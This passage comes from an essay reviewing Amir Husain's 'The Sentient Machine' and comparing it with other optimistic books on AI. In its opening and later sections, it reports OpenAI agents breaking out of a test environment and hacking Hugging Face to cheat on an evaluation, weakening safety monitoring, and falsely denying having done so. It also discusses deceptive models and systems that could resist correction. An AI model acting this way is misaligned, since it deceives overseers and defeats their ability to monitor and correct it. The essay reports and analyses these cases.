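OpenAI has disclosed some real cases that resemble Leahy's imaginary robot. In July 2026 Fortune reported that, by OpenAI's own account, its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. Breaking in was a way to get a better score and required no grudge against Hugging Face.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. On October 20 it described two more, which ABC News reported. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, which shows why it is difficult to rely on an agent's explanations of its own actions. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

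The third case is more encouraging for Husain, because safety testing worked much as he hoped it would. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

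None of these cases shows a model trying to harm people, or one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. Causing human extinction would take far greater abilities than hacking a company, and probably control of weapons, laboratories or factories. But the cases make part of Bostrom's argument more believable, because real systems have got around restrictions and weakened oversight while pursuing fairly ordinary tasks. We also hear only about the incidents that somebody noticed.

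### Work and the new social contract

Husain was gloomier about jobs than about superintelligence. In the WhoWhatWhy interview, he argued that people contribute muscle and mind to economic work. The steam engine began replacing muscle, and people moved into jobs that relied more on thinking. Once machines can think too, he didn't see where everyone would go next. He said new jobs might appear, but not one for each job lost.

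This leaves out work that people value because a human does it. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but fans still watch humans play. Many patients and parents would also prefer a human nurse or teacher to a more skilful machine. But such preferences seem unlikely to keep everybody employed, so Husain still has reason to worry.

His answer is a new social contract, in which technology provides for people's needs and society stops treating paid work as the normal way to earn a living. His model is *Star Trek*, where nobody talks about their paycheck and people spend their time exploring. He didn't say in the interview who would own the machines, how governments would tax them or how much anyone would receive, though how well people without jobs lived would depend on these details.

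Husain expected governments to put the question off. His interviewer, Jeff Schechtman, compared some future jobs to meal kits, which leave customers just enough work to feel they've cooked. Husain agreed that governments might resort to supervision "just for the sake of oversight".

Recent employment figures give his prediction some support. Axios reported in November 2026 on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The gap came from employers not hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause. But the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so work in general isn't disappearing yet.

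Even with a generous income, people would still have to decide what to do all day. Husain argues in the book that we'll still have a purpose "because we will be creators in the universe", free to pursue knowledge. Warwick calls this "cavalier" on his blog, Mal Warwick on Books. He thinks many people, perhaps most, have neither the inclination nor the skills for such a life, and he doubts that arts and crafts would give them enough to do. He prefers the economist Jeremy Rifkin's suggestion that AI could free people to work in charities and community groups.

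Warwick is right if pursuing knowledge means doing research, but it could also mean learning where the trout are in a local river or tracing a family's history, which plenty of people with no interest in universities enjoy. Machines may become better than us at research too. If one proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians who hoped to prove it first would lose that chance. They could still enjoy understanding the proof, just as people enjoy climbing a hill that has a road to the top. Being needed is harder to replace, and Rifkin's charities come closer to offering that than Husain's search for knowledge does.

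### What Husain has said since

Husain returned to these subjects in *The Cybernetic Society* (Basic Books, 2025). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Publishers Weekly describes his main idea as a fusion of human and machine. AI systems give people information, people use it to make decisions, and the results go back into training the machines. People are part of this loop, whereas in *The Sentient Machine* they were starting to leave it.

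According to the review, Husain gives the pitfalls and the benefits equal weight. He is excited about Neom, Saudi Arabia's planned megacity, and about robots in Amazon's warehouses. He also raises unanswered questions about privacy and cost with brain implants such as Neuralink's. The review quotes "bone-chilling" as a description of the autonomous drones and ground vehicles in Ukraine and Gaza. In 2017 he had calmly listed "hunter-killer swarms" alongside crop dusting.

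Husain's Forbes articles have covered news about AI agents and hacking, including "Moltbook, OpenClaw And The Secret Life Of Agents" in February 2026. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million of them. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, called it "mostly just a hall of mirrors". The posts alone can't show that any agent has chosen its own purpose, let alone that it feels anything, even though machines messaging one another can look like a society with a life of its own.

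In April he followed with "AI Just Hacked One Of The World's Most Secure Operating Systems". The alarming headline fits his 2017 argument that attackers would have AI and defenders would need it too. Husain now seems to pay more attention to the harm that existing machines can do, but neither his choice of subjects nor the review of his 2025 book suggests that he now shares Bostrom's fear of superintelligence.

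## Reviews, and comparison with other optimistic books on AI

Most reviewers thought *The Sentient Machine* was a readable introduction to AI, but several found it weaker on the distant future. Library Journal recommended it to readers who fear AI, as "a rational argument and reassurance". Its reviewer found Husain less persuasive on AGI than on narrow systems, but blamed the subject, since we probably couldn't understand a mind without our mental shortcuts. That excuse is generous, because if nobody can tell how such a machine would think, Husain can't reassure anyone about it.

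G. F. Willmetts (2018), in SFcrowsnest's *The Sentient Machine by Amir Husain*, was blunter and thought the last part read as if Husain had run out of ideas, because it gave no arguments for or against what might happen. This is a bit unfair, since Husain does argue there that the search for knowledge gives human life its worth. But that argument gives a reason to want intelligent machines without showing that they would be safe. Willmetts preferred the material on current systems, especially the discussion of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook users' data in political campaigns.

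Lieutenant Commander Matthew Brown reviewed the book in May 2018 for *Proceedings*, the magazine that had published Husain and Allen's article on hyperwar ten months earlier. He called the book a "slender but stirring primer" that probably wouldn't advance anyone's understanding of AI as a field. Brown had served in destroyers and commanded a minesweeper, so he was well placed to judge whether a crew should let machines make decisions in battle. But he mentions warfare only in a list of topics that Husain touches "at the surface level".

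The startup accelerator Founders Space gave the book four stars but said "There's no big idea". Husain's view that people should welcome machines that choose their own purposes is a big idea, but even a friendly reader could miss it because so much of the book is about what AI already does for hospitals, banks and armies.

Library Journal covered the book again in April 2018 in *The Silicon Standard* (Steagall, 2018), alongside Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Toby Walsh's *Machines That Think*. No major newspaper or scholarly journal seems to have reviewed it at length. The book's page at Simon & Schuster, Scribner's parent company, quotes only two publications, Library Journal and The New Yorker, and the New Yorker quotation comes from Tad Friend's essay on AI in general.

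### Surveillance and biased data

According to Library Journal, Husain dismisses worries about privacy as a distraction from the good that AI will do. David Wineberg made a similar complaint on NetGalley, a site where publishers share advance copies with reviewers, writing that Husain "only seems to notice the upside". Wineberg describes a future in which every object around us records something, including our moods, and pocket-sized drones might follow people into their apartments. He adds that many drones will be armed, which he says Husain doesn't discuss.

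In the publisher's excerpt, Husain briefly mentions drones that police cities and swarms that hunt and kill, but he doesn't consider what it would be like to live under them. His wearable doctor, which monitors everything its owner eats, raises the same problem in a milder form. Even if the device worked perfectly, its camera would also record who else was at the table, and an insurer or a jealous husband might want the footage.

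A law could limit who keeps such recordings. Husain's argument that countries must not fall behind their rivals is a weak reason to oppose such a law, because a country would not lose a war by protecting its citizens' privacy at dinner.

Wineberg does credit Husain with taking job losses seriously. Husain says he doesn't want to minimise people's fear of losing their livelihoods, and points out that fewer than ten people own more than the poorest half of humanity.

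A reader named Ana, who reviewed an uncorrected proof on Goodreads, wrote that Husain also leaves out the way algorithms pick up human biases from crime and health records. Narrow systems can already do harm this way. If a city trains a program to predict crime from its arrest records, the program learns where the police have made arrests, which depends partly on where they patrolled. The city then sends more officers to the same streets, they make more arrests there, and the new figures seem to confirm the prediction.

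Ana also objected that most people who worry about AI don't want to reverse its development; they want to know how to go ahead "with eyes wide open", and she didn't think Husain told them.

The book has a lukewarm average of about 3.5 out of five stars from 872 Goodreads ratings, though people also mark books down for being dull or too basic, not only because they disagree with them. One reader found Husain's future unimaginative because AI would do "the exact thing it is already doing, but way better". The interviewer at From the Green Notebook was more impressed and compared the book to Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead*, which anticipated streaming video and internet search.

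### The endorsers

The publisher's page quotes praise from four people, all of whom had ties to Husain or soon formed them. SparkCognition linked Allen and Boeing's Hyslop to him.

Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at CNAS, calls Husain "also a philosopher". In the Green Notebook interview, Husain called Scharre a friend and recommended Scharre's then-forthcoming book, *Army of None*, which he had read in manuscript. CNAS's profile of Husain lists several publications by the two men.

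The fourth is John Chambers, the former head of Cisco. The Conference Board's *John Chambers* lists SparkCognition among his investments. Parsers VC, an investor database, dates the announcement of his investment to February 2018, three months after the book came out, so he may have praised the book before he invested.

Allen's endorsement is a little circular. In a longer version posted by the bookshop Abbey's, he calls Husain "one of the leading theorists" of hyperwar, an idea the two had developed together.

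Authors usually ask people they know for endorsements, so there's nothing improper about this, and Scharre's expertise is real. But a shopper who saw a general and a Boeing executive on the cover might assume they were independent. The reviews by Library Journal and Brown are better evidence of what people with no stake in Husain's success thought of the book.

### Five other optimistic works

Many other writers have argued against fear of AI, often for different reasons. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote *Mind Children* (1988), which Husain recommended. The psychologist Steven Pinker covered AI in a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Byron Reese, another technology entrepreneur from Austin, published *The Fourth Age* the same year. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, wrote *Superagency* (2025) with Greg Beato, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash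 Kapoor wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025).

| | Is superintelligence possible? | Is it near? | Is it dangerous by default? | Restrict development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Husain** | Yes | No | No, but safety needs investment | No, a ban would fail |
| **Moravec** | Yes | Human-level machines within decades | Machines would replace us, which he accepts | No |
| **Pinker** | Not in the all-powerful form people fear | No | No | No |
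| **Reese** | Perhaps, if people are machines | Nobody knows | Unclear | No |
| **Hoffman and Beato** | Left open | Left open | No, if companies release AI gradually | Mostly no |
| **Narayanan and Kapoor** | They doubt the concept is useful | No, big changes take decades | No, if people keep control | Regulate uses more than models |

### Doubts about superintelligence

Reese asks his readers to decide what a person is before they decide what AI can become. If a person is a biological machine, engineers should eventually be able to build something similar. If a person is more than that, AGI may be impossible. Husain takes the first view because he thinks minds are a kind of computation.

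Reese's approach makes it easy to see why intelligent people disagree about AGI. It's less useful for judging the danger, though, because a machine might lack whatever makes people special and still be much better than us at planning a cyberattack.

Pinker thinks people who fear AI confuse being smart with wanting power. Humans evolved to compete with one another, so we imagine that a clever machine would be ambitious too. Husain similarly complains that people judge machines by how human they seem.

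But Pinker also disputes the paperclip argument directly. He says it assumes that engineers smart enough to build an all-powerful machine would put it in charge without testing it, and that a machine smart enough to conquer the world would misunderstand what its makers meant.

The second half of this reply doesn't work, because a machine could fully understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else, just as a salesman can understand his company's mission statement and still work for his bonus.

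The first half is better, because engineers do test their systems. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests, which is what Pinker would expect a sensible company to do. But testing a system can also be dangerous if the system is capable enough. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out while they were being tested.

Pinker also warns that sowing fear about hypothetical disasters, "far from safeguarding the future of humanity, can endanger it" (quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism*, 2023). Husain similarly worried that alarm would delay useful technology. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that warnings have helped to prevent disasters in the past. They add that a new technology could still be more dangerous than anything before it, despite the long decline in violence that Pinker is known for documenting.

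### Ordinary safeguards

Hoffman and Beato put their trust in gradual release. A company gives an early version of its AI to the public, finds out what goes wrong, fixes it and then releases a better one. Cars became safer in roughly this way, as manufacturers and governments learned from accidents. (Hoffman was an early backer of OpenAI and sat on its board, so he too had a financial interest in optimism.)

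Gradual release works well when faults show up early and hurt only a few people. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, for example, customers complain and the company corrects it. Gradual release works much less well for the system Bostrom feared, which behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, have a more detailed plan. They mean that AI will change the world slowly, because businesses and governments need decades to reorganise their work around it. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity.

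They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A program capable of running a power grid can't do so until someone connects it to one. People can therefore test it in less important jobs first, limit its access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. This is a much fuller answer to Bostrom than Husain's call to invest in safe and explainable AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people withholding power from their machines, but Husain thinks competition will push people to hand it over. The pressure is greatest in war, which Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out. Both sides could therefore be right in different settings, since a bank can survive losing a few customers because it checks its AI's decisions, but a warship might not survive waiting for its captain's approval.

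Monitoring, one of the protections the plan relies on, may also be harder than Narayanan and Kapoor hoped. In 2026, OpenAI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### Welcoming our successors

Moravec is the most radical of the five. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) lists him among several futurists who argued that AI would overtake human intelligence early this century.

He reached his date by estimating how much computing a brain does. Engineers could imitate the retina's image processing, which he thought took about a billion calculations per second. Scaling up to the whole brain gave him about 10 trillion. He then extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

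Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10 trillion calculations per second in 2002, at a much higher price, but it didn't produce a human-like mind because nobody knew how to program it to think. Moravec had estimated the computing power such a mind would need without knowing how to build the rest of it. Even so, his general timescale looks better now than Husain's.

Moravec also anticipated Husain's argument about rivals by almost thirty years. He wrote that if the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would fall to foreign armies or lose out to its trading partners, and that if all of humanity stopped, an asteroid or a virus would eventually wipe us out.

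In "Mind Children" (1988), Hans Moravec is franker than other optimists about what will become of humans. He compares intelligent machines to children who will look after us for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while we "silently fade away". He suggests that people could go with them if a robot surgeon copied the brain into a computer, layer by layer, until the patient's mind was running on the machine.

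In an earlier survey with the same title, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) calls this kind of attitude "Let the Smarter Beings Win". Moravec's comparison to children is flawed. Parents accept that their children will outlive them partly because they love them and have passed on some of what they care about, but Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed gives us no reason to think that machines would inherit our values. Parents would also die anyway, whereas people pushed aside by machines might have had many good years left.

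Like the doubters, Husain says that AGI is a long way off. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects engineers to manage the danger, and like Moravec, he looks forward to machines with purposes of their own. These views are consistent with each other, but he is much less clear than Moravec about whether people would survive to benefit from such machines.

His reassurances also depend on one another. For things to go well on his account, there has to be enough time for safety research, the research has to succeed, and countries racing against each other have to use the results. If the first has an 80% chance, and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the chance of all three is about 51%. These numbers are invented, and we might survive even if one of the steps failed. But a reader who finds each of Husain's points fairly plausible should be much less confident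 that all of them are right.

### The book's influence

The 139-entry bibliography of Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey includes Pinker, Shermer and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but not Husain. The standard for inclusion wasn't high, since the survey also cites Medium posts, personal blogs and a Wikipedia article.

The survey may have overlooked Husain's book, but most of his arguments were already familiar by 2017, so writers could cite better-known people for them. The survey separates "denialists", who dismiss the danger, from "skeptics", who accept some risk but doubt its extent and want more research. Husain would probably count as a skeptic, since he wanted more spending on safety.

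*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots, includes the book as number 816 on its list of source works. The list also includes nonfiction by Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The book's inclusion is ironic, since Husain complained about "Terminator-like" fears, but a place on such a long list isn't much evidence of influence.

Husain has probably mattered more in defense circles. His CNAS profile lists him with Scharre and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, on a paper about American competitiveness in AI and on the launch of the think tank's AI task force. The profile also calls *The Sentient Machine* a bestseller, but his company and his work with Allen probably did at least as much to get him into those circles.
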